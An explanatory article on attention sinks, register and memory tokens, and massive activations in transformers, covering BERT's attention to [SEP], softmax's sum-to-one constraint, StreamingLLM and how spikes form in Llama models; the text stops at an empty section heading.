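# Register tokens, memory tokens and attention sinks in transformers

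## What can a transformer do with a token that has no content?

A transformer is a neural network that represents its input as a sequence of vectors and mixes information between them in each layer. Large language models and many image classifiers are transformers. Most positions in the sequence stand for a piece of the input, such as a fragment of a word or a small square of a picture. Some stand for no piece of the input, such as the marker that opens a text or an extra vector that engineers append to the sequence. Others stand for a piece, such as a comma or a patch of blank sky, but the network makes almost no use of its content. The term *non-semantic position* covers both cases.

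Trained transformers make heavy use of tokens that have no content. In many language models, the first token of a text receives a very large share of the attention, whatever the word is. Researchers call such a position an *attention sink*. Some image models use blank patches in a similar way. Engineers also add tokens without content on purpose, such as register tokens in vision transformers, memory tokens in language transformers, and global tokens in models whose ordinary tokens see only part of the sequence. Researchers disagree about why networks rely on these tokens. Large networks may have spare capacity, so that training turns idle positions into scratch space, or the architecture may require it, since the attention formula makes every head put its attention somewhere.

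### How information moves between positions

A tokenizer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding table maps each token to a vector. These vectors had 512 numbers in the original transformer (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*) and have 4,096 in Llama 2 7B, an open language model from Meta. Every layer adds its output to the vector at each position, and this running sum is called the *residual stream*. *Alice's Adventures in a differentiable wonderland* (Scardapane, 2024), a textbook on neural networks, describes the parts of a layer as reading from the stream and writing back to it. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, whatever one layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it.

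Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block processes each position separately, so tokens can affect one another only through attention. A token without content therefore affects the rest of the sequence only through the attention it receives and the vector it supplies.

An attention block contains several *heads* working in parallel. From the vector at each position, a head computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value*, using three learned matrices. Scardapane compares the operation to a dictionary in a programming language, which returns the value stored under the key that matches a query. Attention is a softer version: it compares the query with every key and returns a blend of all the values, in proportion to how well their keys match. For the token at position $i$,

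$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$ is the score of token $j$ for query $i$, and $d$ is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with $d$. The *softmax* function turns the scores into the weights $A_{ij}$, and $o_i$ is the head's output. The block joins the outputs of its heads, multiplies them by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. The original transformer had eight heads in each attention block. Llama 2 7B has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, or 1,024 in all.

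Normalization is the remaining piece. In most current language models each block works on a rescaled copy of the residual stream, an arrangement with the name *pre-norm*. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the version that the Llama models use, which divides a vector $h$ by its own length and multiplies it by a constant:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d_{\text{model}}}\; \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert} .$$

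Normalizing a vector before each block preserves its direction but not its length. A learned scale for each coordinate usually follows, which Sun and colleagues fold into the next weight matrix. If the vector at one position is a thousand times longer than its neighbours, it enters the next attention block at the same length as they do, while the residual stream still carries it at full length. Vaswani and colleagues instead normalized the stream itself after each addition, so no such length could build up.

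Models that generate text from left to right also apply a *causal mask*, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity so that each token attends only to itself and to earlier ones. The first token has none before it, so it attends only to itself. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) points out that its vector in every layer therefore depends on its own embedding and nothing else in the text. It is also the only token that every other token can attend to. Vision transformers and text encoders such as BERT (Google, 2018) have no causal mask, so any position can take in information from any other.

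### The weights must sum to one

Softmax exponentiates the attention scores, which makes every weight positive, then divides by their sum, which makes the weights for each query add up to one. A head therefore has no direct way to return nothing. Giving every token a low score does not help, because only the differences between scores matter. If all three available tokens score −10, each still gets a third of the weight. Even when none of the available tokens is relevant, the head still adds a weighted average of their values to the residual stream.

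If three content tokens all score 0 for some query, each gets a weight of 1/3. If their values are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3), the head outputs their average, (2, 2). Adding a fourth token with a score of 5 and a value of (0, 0) raises the softmax denominator from 3 to about 151.4, because e^5 is about 148.4 and e^0 is 1. The new token gets 148.4/151.4, or about 98% of the weight, and each content token's weight falls from 33% to about 0.66%. The output is now about (0.04, 0.04), which points in the same direction but is about 50 times shorter.

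The head outputs almost nothing for this query, even though the architecture has no explicit mechanism for turning a head off. This requires only one position with a high-scoring key and a value close to zero. The scores depend on the query, so for another query the fourth token might score −5 while one content token scores 3, and the head would then work normally.

The added token needs a higher score to get the same share of the weight in a longer text. With 1,000 content tokens at score 0 instead of three, a score of 5 gives the added token only 13% of the weight, and it would need a score of about 10.8 to get back to 98%. The required score grows with the logarithm of the number of content tokens, so long texts make this harder, but not by much.

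If the fourth token's value is (10, −10) instead of zero and the scores stay the same, the output becomes roughly (9.8, −9.8), and every query with similar scores receives nearly the same vector. The attention weights are identical in the two cases, so a plot of the weights alone would show that the head attends mostly to one token, but not whether that token brings the head's output close to zero or supplies almost all of it.

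*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes the sum-to-one constraint as a widely discussed explanation of sinks. Under this explanation, a query with no relevant key must still distribute its attention because the weights sum to one, and the excess collects on particular tokens. The arithmetic proves that a sink can absorb this excess, but experiments are needed to show that trained networks form sinks for this reason.

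### Which tokens have no content?

Many language models place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, identical for every input, before the text. Gu and colleagues note that the first token can be a sink without being BOS, so the sink does not depend on the special symbol. During training, developers typically join documents and cut them into chunks of equal length, so a chunk may open with any token from the middle of a sentence.

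*What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) describes the two markers that preprocessing adds to BERT's input. [CLS] goes at the beginning, and [SEP] goes at the end and also between texts when there are several, such as a question and the passage that answers it. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) observes that neither marker corresponds to a word of natural language. The position of [CLS] at the front has no meaning either. Yet BERT classifies a text using the final vector at [CLS], which by then summarizes the input.

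Vision transformers adopted the same device. Such a model cuts an image into square patches, flattens each into a list of pixel values and multiplies it by a learned matrix to get a token. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 yields 196 tokens. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced this design, added a [class] token and used its output to represent the whole image. The extra token turned out to be optional, because averaging the patch vectors at the end worked about equally well with the right learning rate. A first attempt at averaging had performed very poorly because the learning rate was unsuitable.

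The [class] token, register tokens and memory tokens are all learned tokens that designers add to the input. Each is an extra row in the input matrix whose entries are model parameters, so it starts out the same for every image or text and becomes specific to an input only as attention feeds information into it. An image patch, by contrast, always has some content. Even a patch of clear sky shows that the sky is clear. A patch becomes a non-semantic position only if the network largely ignores its content.

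Pause tokens and filler tokens also carry no content, but people insert them to give a model more computation before it answers. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that these tokens enlarge the class of functions that a fixed-depth transformer with constant numerical precision can compute. Sinks, registers and memory tokens matter instead for the attention they draw and the vectors they pass to other positions. Writers use these terms loosely, though, and *Catch Your Breath* (2025) lists memory tokens and registers alongside filler tokens as names for content-free inputs.

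### Three uses for such a position

The worked example shows one use for such a token, which is to receive unused attention. The head puts its weight on a position whose value vector is near zero, so it adds almost nothing to the representation it is updating. This is called a *no-op*, and the position does not need to hold any information about the input for it to work.

A non-semantic position can also store information. In one layer it attends to the content tokens and gathers information from them, the residual stream carries the result forward, and a later layer or a final classifier uses it. BERT's [CLS] token works this way for classification, and memory tokens were designed to store information in the same way.

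A token with no content can also act as a relay, gathering information from many tokens and passing it on to many others. The gain depends on how far ordinary tokens can attend. With full attention, any two tokens are already one step apart. Vaswani and colleagues calculated that if each token attends only to a neighbourhood of $r$ tokens in a sequence of $n$, the longest path between two tokens grows to the order of $n/r$ layers. For 4,096 tokens and a neighbourhood of 256, that is about 16 layers. Adding a single token that attends to every token, and that every token can attend to, cuts the longest path to two layers.

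A relay works by *broadcast*, meaning that many positions read the same non-zero vector from one position. But a broadcast is not always a relay, because the vector may contain no information about the input. If BOS is the first token of a language model with a causal mask, its vector is the same for every text. Later tokens may all read a large value from it, but that value only acts as a constant that the head adds. For the same reason, the first token in such a model cannot store a summary of the text or relay one part of it to another, so neither function can explain why it attracts so much attention. A [class] token or a register in a vision transformer does not have this restriction and could in principle serve in all three ways, even in different heads of the same layer.

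### When does a position count as a sink?

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, give a formal definition for a single head. Choose a set of queries $I$ and a small number $\epsilon$. Position $s$ is an *ε-attention sink* for those queries if

$$A_{is} \ge 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } i \in I .$$

With $\epsilon = 0$, every query in the set puts all its weight on $s$. The fourth token in the worked example is a sink for its query at $\epsilon = 0.02$. Fesser and colleagues also use a continuous measure, the average weight that the queries in $I$ give to $s$. Neither measure involves the values, so a sink can be either a dead end or a source of information. Su and colleagues count a token as a sink only if it contributes little meaning relative to the attention it gets, which nearly rules out informative sinks by definition. The weight-only definition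 is the better one to work with, since researchers are still trying to find out whether sinks carry information.

To describe a whole model, researchers compute a *sink ratio*, the share of attention heads that have a sink as defined by a stated threshold. They usually follow the method of Gu and colleagues, who feed the model a text of $T$ tokens and, in each head, average the weight that position $k$ receives from all the queries that can attend to it. They count the head if this average exceeds the threshold, divide the count by the number of heads in the model, and average the result over many texts. Gu and colleagues mostly apply the measure to the first token, with a threshold of 0.3 and $T = 64$. Sun and colleagues use the same numbers but count a head if any position in the first half of the text exceeds the threshold. They also divide the total weight a position receives by $T$,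 whatever the position, which gives the same average for the first token but makes the threshold harder to reach for later ones.

Is 0.3 a demanding threshold? If every query spread its attention evenly over the tokens it can see, the first token would average about 7% in a text of 64 tokens, so a head has to exceed the even spread about fourfold. Gu and colleagues say plainly that there is no principled way to find the best threshold. They chose 0.3 because it is strict and because the result then depends less on the length of the text. Some dependence remains, with longer texts tending to give lower ratios, so two sink ratios are comparable only at the same $T$. (They too write $\epsilon$ for the threshold, but a larger value makes their test stricter and Fesser and colleagues' test looser.)

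Other thresholds are not interchangeable with this one. Su and colleagues describe a test that compares the total attention a token receives with the average total across tokens, and they give 1,000 times the average as an example threshold. Each query's attention weights sum to one, so that average is always one, and a token can pass only if there are more than 1,000 queries, which means no token in a 64-token text could count as a sink.

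By Gu and colleagues' measure, the first token is a sink in 77% of the heads in GPT2-XL, 92% in Llama 2 7B and 99% in Llama 3 8B. With texts of randomly chosen tokens, the figures for the two Llama models were still 90% and 91%, so the sink hardly depends on the input making sense. Sun and colleagues trained their own 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model and got 46%. Their formula counts every head that the first-token version would count, so it can't explain the lower figure. The amount of training is a likelier cause. They used 100 billion tokens, far fewer than Meta used for the original models, and when they doubled that to 200 billion, the ratio rose to 63%.

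## Why did BERT attend so much to [SEP] and [CLS]?

BERT's input has a [SEP] marker at the end of each text. *What Does BERT Look At?* measured attention in BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, and found that [SEP] received over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. Most passages were 128 tokens long and contained two [SEP] tokens, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give them about 1.6% of its weight. [CLS] drew more attention in the early layers, and periods and commas drew more in the last ones. A second version of BERT, trained on lowercased text, showed a similar pattern, so this is probably not an accident of one training run.

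[SEP] and [CLS] appear in every input, and BERT's training, which consists largely of predicting hidden words, never hides them. Periods and commas are the most common tokens in the data apart from "the". All these tokens are therefore reliably available for a head to attend to.

When heads update [SEP], over 90% of their attention goes to [SEP] itself and to the other [SEP]. If [SEP] collected a summary of its paragraph for other tokens to read, these heads should attend broadly over the paragraph. The paper therefore suggests that attending to [SEP] is a no-op, used when a head's function doesn't apply to a word. For example, in the tenth head of layer 8, the object of a verb attends to its verb. The most-attended word is the right verb for 86.8% of objects, compared with 40.0% for always guessing the word at one fixed distance. Words other than nouns have no such verb to find, and they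 mostly attend to [SEP].

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied BERT's attention after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. They sorted about 400 attention maps by hand into five patterns and trained a classifier to sort the rest. One pattern was a vertical stripe, which appears when all tokens attend to the same few positions. The stripes fell almost entirely on [CLS] and [SEP], although they had expected some to fall on nouns, verbs or negations that mattered for the task. Fine-tuning mainly changed the last two layers, and they concluded that the stripes generally come from the original training.

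They also disabled heads by making them attend equally to all tokens. On every task, disabling at least one of the heads improved the score, and the largest gain from a single head was between 0.1 and 1.2 percentage points, depending on the task. Disabling the whole first layer added 3.2 points on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, though some of that gain may be due to chance because RTE is a small dataset. The results suggest that BERT has more heads than these tasks need, but they don't show what a head gains by attending to [SEP].

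### What can the gradient test show?

*What Does BERT Look At?* tested the no-op idea with gradients. For each attention weight, it computed how fast the error on hidden words changes as that weight changes. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for that attention become very small. In the notation of the previous section, with $L$ for the error,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j .$$

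The gradient is small if the value vector $v_j$ is short, if it points in a direction that later layers don't use, or if the head's output hardly matters for this token. A no-op requires one of the first two.

A small gradient does not mean that the model could do without [SEP], though. The formula changes one attention weight and holds the others fixed, which softmax does not allow. A head can only take weight off [SEP] by putting it on other tokens, and that could change the output a lot.

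The gradient also leaves out the size of the attention weight. Suppose [SEP] has a weight of 0.6 and a gradient of 0.1, while a word has a weight of 0.01 and a gradient of 1. Multiplying weight by gradient gives a rough estimate of each token's effect, which is 0.06 for [SEP] and 0.01 for the word. By this estimate, [SEP] matters more even though its gradient is ten times smaller. And because a gradient only describes small changes, it can't show what would happen if the vector at [SEP] were removed.

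The test also used only the error on hidden words, so it could have missed a summary of each text. Such a summary would probably help most with BERT's other training task, which was to judge whether the second text really followed the first.

### A large weight on a short vector

A more direct approach is to measure what each token adds to the output. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) did this by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to. That vector is the value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it, which is the form that reaches the residual stream.

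If a head puts 90% of its weight on [SEP], with vector (1, 0), and 10% on a word with vector (0, 12), the output is (0.9, 1.2), so the word contributes more than [SEP] does. With these weights, the word contributes more whenever its vector is more than nine times as long as [SEP]'s. Such ratios are possible in BERT, where Kobayashi and colleagues found lengths from 0.96 to 12.66 in the head with the widest spread.

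They applied the measure to 992 of the Wikipedia passages from the earlier study. [SEP], [CLS] and punctuation still had very large attention weights, but their contributions were generally small. For [SEP], the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the more attention it received, the shorter its vector tended to be. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. This is better evidence for the no-op than the gradients, because it shows how a head can put most of its weight on a token and still take little from it.

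Like the markers, common words had short vectors compared with rare words. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75, but between frequency rank and attention weight it was only 0.06. BERT seems to reduce the influence of common words by shortening their vectors, and [SEP] may be an extreme case.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure on a German-to-English translation model, comparing its word matches with those marked by human annotators. In the best layer, matching words by attention weight alone gave an error rate of 29.8%, and including vector length reduced it to 25.0%.

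The same arithmetic weakens one of the earlier arguments against the idea that [SEP] holds a summary. Even if heads at the [SEP] position put 90% of their weight on short [SEP] vectors, the other 10% could still supply much of their output there. [SEP] could therefore gather some information about its paragraph, though other tokens seem to receive little of it.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* reached a similar result with linear algebra. Each value vector in BERT-base has 64 numbers, so in a passage of 128 tokens many value vectors are combinations of others, and infinitely many sets of attention weights produce the same output. The paper removed the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and called the rest *effective attention*. The peak at [SEP] in the middle layers disappeared, and so did a sharp peak at punctuation in the last layers. However, Kobayashi and colleagues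 point out that this method only separates weights that cancel from weights that don't, and ignores how much the remaining weights contribute.

### Do [CLS] and punctuation store anything?

[CLS] holds a summary of the input by the end of the network, but this role poorly explains the attention it receives. Heads attend to [CLS] most in the early layers, long before the last layer, where [CLS] itself attends very broadly to gather information. *What Does BERT Look At?* reports that the attention from [CLS] in the last layer has an entropy of 3.89 nats, the same as an even spread over about 49 tokens.

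*A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of more than 150 studies, still described the functions of special tokens as "not yet well understood". It noted that every token's vector contains some information about the sentence. It also warned against studying only the attention between words, since part of a sentence's structure might be stored in [CLS].

The pattern also depends on the training data. Sharma and Fard (2022), in *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, trained a BERT-base model from scratch on Java code. Average attention to [CLS] and [SEP] stayed between 0 and 10% across layers, compared with 0 to 60% in English. Identifiers (the names of variables, functions and classes) received 30 to 45% in all but the last layer, where separators such as semicolons and braces received the most.

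[CLS] was also a weaker summary of code than a weighted sum of the identifier vectors. Sharma and Fard kept BERT fixed and trained a small classifier on its vectors to detect pairs of programs that do the same thing. Replacing [CLS] with the weighted sum raised the F1 score by 4% at the final output and by much more in the lower layers.

So BERT's architecture alone does not cause the heavy attention to special tokens. It's less clear whether the Java model lacks sinks. Identifiers and separators are the most frequent tokens in code, so they would get a large share of attention even from heads that attend evenly. The model also trained for only four days on one GPU, with about 165,000 code samples. Sinks in language models grow with training, so a longer run might have produced stronger ones. Semicolons and braces may also play the same role in Java that [SEP] plays in English, but attention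 weights alone can't show whether they do.

The best case for storage comes from punctuation in newer models that generate text from left to right. *SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports that separators such as commas, periods and line breaks draw a lot of attention in Llama 3 8B. The first token, the usual sink in these models, has no earlier text to attend to, but a comma does, so it could hold a summary of the preceding phrase.

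They tested this, without retraining the model, by letting each token attend only to the first three tokens, the nearest 256 tokens and every earlier separator. This reduced the keys and values kept in memory to 47% of the usual amount. The model solved 77.2% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 77.3% with full attention. Removing the distant separators and widening the window to 380 tokens used the same amount of memory, but the score fell to about 71%. Keeping every fourth token instead of the separators used slightly more memory and gave about 72%.

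The last comparison is the most informative, because it shows that keeping separators helps more than keeping arbitrary tokens from the same text. If separators only absorbed unused attention, keeping distant ones should hardly help, since the model could still use the first tokens and any nearby punctuation for a no-op. However, the experiment doesn't rule out that some heads depend on distant separators as places to put unused attention.

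Chen and colleagues also hid a fact in a long text and asked models to retrieve it. The models usually succeeded, which the researchers took as proof that separators had stored the fact. But these models kept full attention in their first and last layers, where later tokens could still attend directly to the fact. The mathematics results are therefore stronger evidence.

None of this contradicts the findings on [SEP] in BERT. A comma in Llama 3 can store a phrase while [SEP] in BERT serves mostly as a no-op, because they are different tokens in different kinds of model.

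### Why a no-op produces extreme values

If heads do use [SEP] to add nothing, softmax makes this difficult. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) came to the problem through *quantization*, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computation. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values. If these cover 0 to 735, neighbouring values are about 2.9 apart, and an ordinary activation of 1 rounds to zero.

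Bondarenko and colleagues found a few such extreme activations in BERT, with values more than six standard deviations from the mean in the feed-forward outputs of layers 10 and 11. Over 97% of them occurred at [SEP], periods and commas, and in only a few coordinates. The attention head that works on the coordinate with the most extreme values put almost all its attention on these same tokens, and their value vectors were small.

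One explanation starts with softmax, which never gives a token a weight of exactly zero. Raising [SEP]'s share of attention from 99% to 99.9% requires increasing its score by about 2.3 relative to the other tokens' scores, and each further tenfold cut in the other tokens' share requires about the same increase again. Because the weights never reach zero, the gradient never vanishes completely, and training can keep pushing the scores apart.

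Normalization makes this much harder. BERT rescales each vector before the next attention block, which limits how far one coordinate can stand out. For example, in a vector of 768 numbers (the size in BERT-base) where all but one are around 1, an outlier of 10 becomes about 9.4 after normalization, and an outlier of 100 becomes only about 26.7. A tenfold increase in the feed-forward output thus yields less than a threefold increase in the attention block's input. The previous layer therefore has to produce enormous values to create large gaps between scores.

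If this account is right, giving heads an easier way to output zero should remove the extremes. Bondarenko and colleagues tried two methods. The first, *clipped softmax*, stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(x)+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big), \qquad \zeta \ge 1,\ \gamma \le 0 .$$

With $\zeta=1$ and $\gamma=-0.03$, every attention weight below about 2.9% becomes exactly zero. The weights no longer have to sum to one, and a head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens outputs zero. Clipped weights also pass back no gradient, so they don't cause activation outliers to keep growing.

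The second method is gated attention. For each head and token, a small learned function maps the token's vector to a number between 0 and 1, which multiplies the head's output. This increases BERT-base's parameter count by less than 0.009%.

They trained BERT, OPT-125m (a small left-to-right language model) and a small vision transformer from scratch with each method. The language models' scores below are perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The vision transformer's scores are accuracies on ImageNet, a standard image classification dataset.

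| Model | Attention | Score at full precision | Largest activation | Score at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| BERT | Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
| BERT | Gated | 4.45 | 39.2 | 4.65 |
| OPT-125m | Ordinary | 15.84 | 340 | 21.18 |
| OPT-125m | Clipped softmax | 16.29 | 63.2 | 37.20 |
| OPT-125m | Gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 16.02 |
| Vision transformer | Ordinary | 80.75% | 359 | 69.24% |
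| Vision transformer | Clipped softmax | 80.89% | 73.7 | 79.77% |
| Vision transformer | Gated | 81.01% | 79.8 | 79.82% |

Ordinary BERT becomes useless when quantized to 8 bits, while both modified versions lose very little performance. A further comparison shows that the benefit comes from exact zeros. When the formula allowed exact ones but no exact zeros ($\zeta=1.03$, $\gamma=0$), BERT's largest activation stayed at 741. With exact zeros alone, it dropped to 20. These experiments are stronger evidence than the attention maps because they change the supposed cause and the effect largely disappears.

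Clipped softmax made OPT worse, and Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain why. The causal mask may be part of the reason. They matched the amount of clipping to the length of the text because the average attention weight is one divided by that length. But in a left-to-right model such as OPT, the tenth token can attend to only ten tokens, so its average weight is 10% however long the text is.

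The gate worked less well in a larger model. In OPT-1.3B, it cut the largest activation from 428 to 67 and the 8-bit perplexity from 990 to 30, still far above the 12.2 at full precision. This was the largest model trained for the paper, and it was trained only briefly, so the idea wasn't tested at scale until later work on gates and softmax replacements.

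## How does an attention sink form inside a language model?

BERT's extreme values occurred mostly at [SEP] and punctuation. In models that generate text from left to right, they usually occur at the first token, and researchers trying to save memory discovered how much these models depend on it.

A language model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows with the text. Keeping only the most recent tokens limits its size, but Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) showed in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that this can ruin a model's predictions as soon as the first tokens drop out. They ran Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. The perplexity was 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, and 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. The content of those four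 tokens hardly mattered, since replacing them with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the collapse to losing the sink's term, which makes up most of the softmax denominator. In the worked example with four tokens, removing the sink would make the head's output vector about 50 times longer. When this happens in many heads at once, later layers receive inputs unlike any they received in training.

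The term "attention sink" comes from graph theory, according to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, a 2025 retrospective by the study's first author. A sink in a directed graph has edges coming in and none going out. The comparison is loose, because every token that attends to an attention sink also receives its value vector.

The remedy, StreamingLLM, permanently keeps the first four tokens alongside a sliding window of recent ones. It numbers the tokens by their place in the cache rather than in the text, so distances between them never exceed those the model can handle. Several model families ran stably this way over 4 million tokens, up to 22 times faster than recomputing the window for each new token. The method doesn't lengthen the model's memory, because the model can no longer use tokens that have left the window.

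Xiao and colleagues argue that models spread the sink over several initial tokens because their training texts had no consistent first token. Their results support this only for Llama 2 7B, whose perplexity was 3,360 with no initial tokens kept, 11.9 with one, 10.5 with two and 9.6 with four. Falcon-7B, MPT-7B and Pythia-12B recovered almost completely with one. Falcon and Pythia had not collapsed even with none, when their perplexities were 17.9 and 21.6, compared with about 12 with one.

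To test the idea, they trained three models with 160 million parameters each. The first was ordinary, and the second had the same learned sink token before every training text. The third had an extra 1 in its softmax denominator, which is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are zero. The table gives their perplexities with 1,024 tokens in the cache.

| Model | No initial tokens | One initial token | Four initial tokens |
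|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 |
| Zero key and value | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The model with a learned sink token needs only that token, as predicted, but its advantage over the ordinary model with one initial token is small. It also depends on its sink much more than the ordinary model does. The model with a zero token still came to rely on its first tokens, which is more puzzling because the zero token gives every head a no-op. This is possibly because the zero token's score is fixed at 0, so a head can favour it only by lowering the scores of all the content tokens. Raising the score of one sink may be easier to learn.

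### A few enormous numbers

These experiments show that models depend on the first token, but not how it gets such high scores. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2024) found that the first token also has massive activations, which they define as numbers in the residual stream that exceed 100 and are at least roughly 1,000 times the median.

In Llama 2 7B, a short text produces about 40,000 numbers at each layer, and at most four of them are massive. In one example, their absolute values were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, against a median of 0.2. The massive values occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break. Llama 2 13B has them only at the first token. Mixtral 8x7B also has them at other delimiters and at words such as "and" and "of".

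The massive activations of Llama 2 7B appear abruptly in layer 2 of 32 and barely change until layer 30. From layer 3 on, attention concentrates on the tokens that carry them. Mingjie Sun and colleagues set the four massive values to zero where they first appear. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no such effect. Replacing the massive values with their averages over 100 texts also did no harm. The model therefore depends on these values, but they can be the same for every text.

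### From spike to sink, step by step

Shangwen Sun and colleagues worked out how a massive activation, or *spike*, turns a token into a sink. They analyzed Llama 2 7B in detail, and other Llama and Qwen models follow the same broad pattern.

Because of the causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, so the attention block just multiplies its normalized vector by a matrix that is the same for every text. In the early layers, this matrix turns the vector towards one particular direction, which triggers the spike. When every token in the vocabulary was placed at the first position, over 98% spiked in each of seven models, including 31,887 out of 32,000 in Llama 2 7B. Most of the tokens that didn't spike there were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly moved from their starting values in training. At later positions, the tokens that had spiked at the first position rarely did so.

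An experiment by Gu and colleagues supports this step. They gave models a text of one repeated token. In Llama and Mistral models, every position then averages identical values, so it gets the same output as the first token. Because all positions spike, none stands out, and the sink ratio of Llama 2 7B dropped from 92% to zero. GPT2-XL adds a different learned vector at each position, which keeps the positions distinct, and its sink ratio dropped only from 77% to 62%.

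An early feed-forward block produces the spike itself. In Llama models, this block computes two linear functions of its input, passes one of them through a curve called SiLU, and multiplies the results together. For the tokens that spike, the curve returns almost exactly what goes in, so the output is a product of two linear functions. In the few coordinates that spike, this product depends almost entirely on one direction $s$, a vector of length 1:

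$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d_{\text{model}} \cos^2\theta .$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the normalized input, $\theta$ is its angle to $s$, and $\lambda_k$ is very large for the spiking coordinates. In Llama 2 7B, with 4,096 coordinates, a vector in a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64, which makes the output about $\lambda_k$. A vector with a cosine of 0.5 gives an output 1,024 times as large. All the spiking coordinates respond to nearly the same $s$, so they rise together and in fixed proportions.

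Other researchers have narrowed the trigger down further. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a single hidden unit in the feed-forward block of Llama 2 7B that responds strongly to the first token and feeds into a few coordinates, including 2533. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one coordinate of the block's input, whose position is fixed for each model, controls the spike, and also derives a quadratic form for the output. The two accounts would agree if $s$ points mostly along that coordinate.

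After this block, the residual stream carries the spike through most of the network. Later blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates, too small to change the spike much. Near the end, one or more blocks cancel it by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block in layer 2 creates the spike and the one in layer 31 removes it.

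Normalization then makes the spiking tokens nearly identical. Suppose that the two larger of the four values from Llama 2 7B belong to the first token and the two smaller to a period. The first token's vector is about 3,044 long, since the other 4,094 coordinates add almost nothing. RMSNorm multiplies it by 64/3,044, which turns 2,622 and 1,547 into 55.1 and 32.5 and an ordinary coordinate of 0.2 into 0.004. The period's vector is about 933 long, and its 802 and 477 become 55.0 and 32.7. The next attention block therefore receives almost the same vector for both tokens, even though their content and the sizes of their spikes differed.

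Li and colleagues measured the first token's vector after the learned scale that follows RMSNorm and found that its largest coordinate was still about 260 times the average one.

A key is this vector multiplied by a learned matrix. With only two coordinates that matter, the key is a blend of two rows of that matrix and hardly varies from text to text. Whether the token becomes a sink now depends on the head. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this constant key than to the keys of content tokens, so the spiking token gets the highest score almost regardless of the text. In other heads they lie closer to the content keys, and no sink forms. (Larger heads have more room to keep the two kinds of key apart, and they do form more sinks.)

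Gu and colleagues had already found the same geometry in Llama 3 8B. The first token's key is shorter than the others, so its high scores must come from its small angle to the queries. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that scores between ordinary tokens tend to be negative, while those for spiking tokens are slightly positive, and that difference is enough to form a sink.

### Why a comma or a line break can do the same

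A period in the middle of a text can become nearly as isolated as the first token, even though it can attend to everything before it. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that the embeddings of delimiters point in almost the same direction as the learned scale in early normalization layers. The scale therefore enlarges them more than other tokens. A delimiter's query gives the delimiter itself a high score, so in many heads it attends mostly to itself. The same fixed map then turns it towards $s$, and the feed-forward block amplifies it.

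This explains why certain kinds of content-poor tokens can spike anywhere in a text. It doesn't obviously explain why the first period or line break spikes in Llama 2 7B but later ones don't.

Li and colleagues changed the attention mask in Llama 2 7B so that the token at index 10 could attend only to itself, and that token became a sink. The same change had the same effect in Llama 3 8B. This is good causal evidence that the first token in these models becomes a sink because it can attend only to itself, rather than because of its place in the text.

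### When do sinks appear in training?

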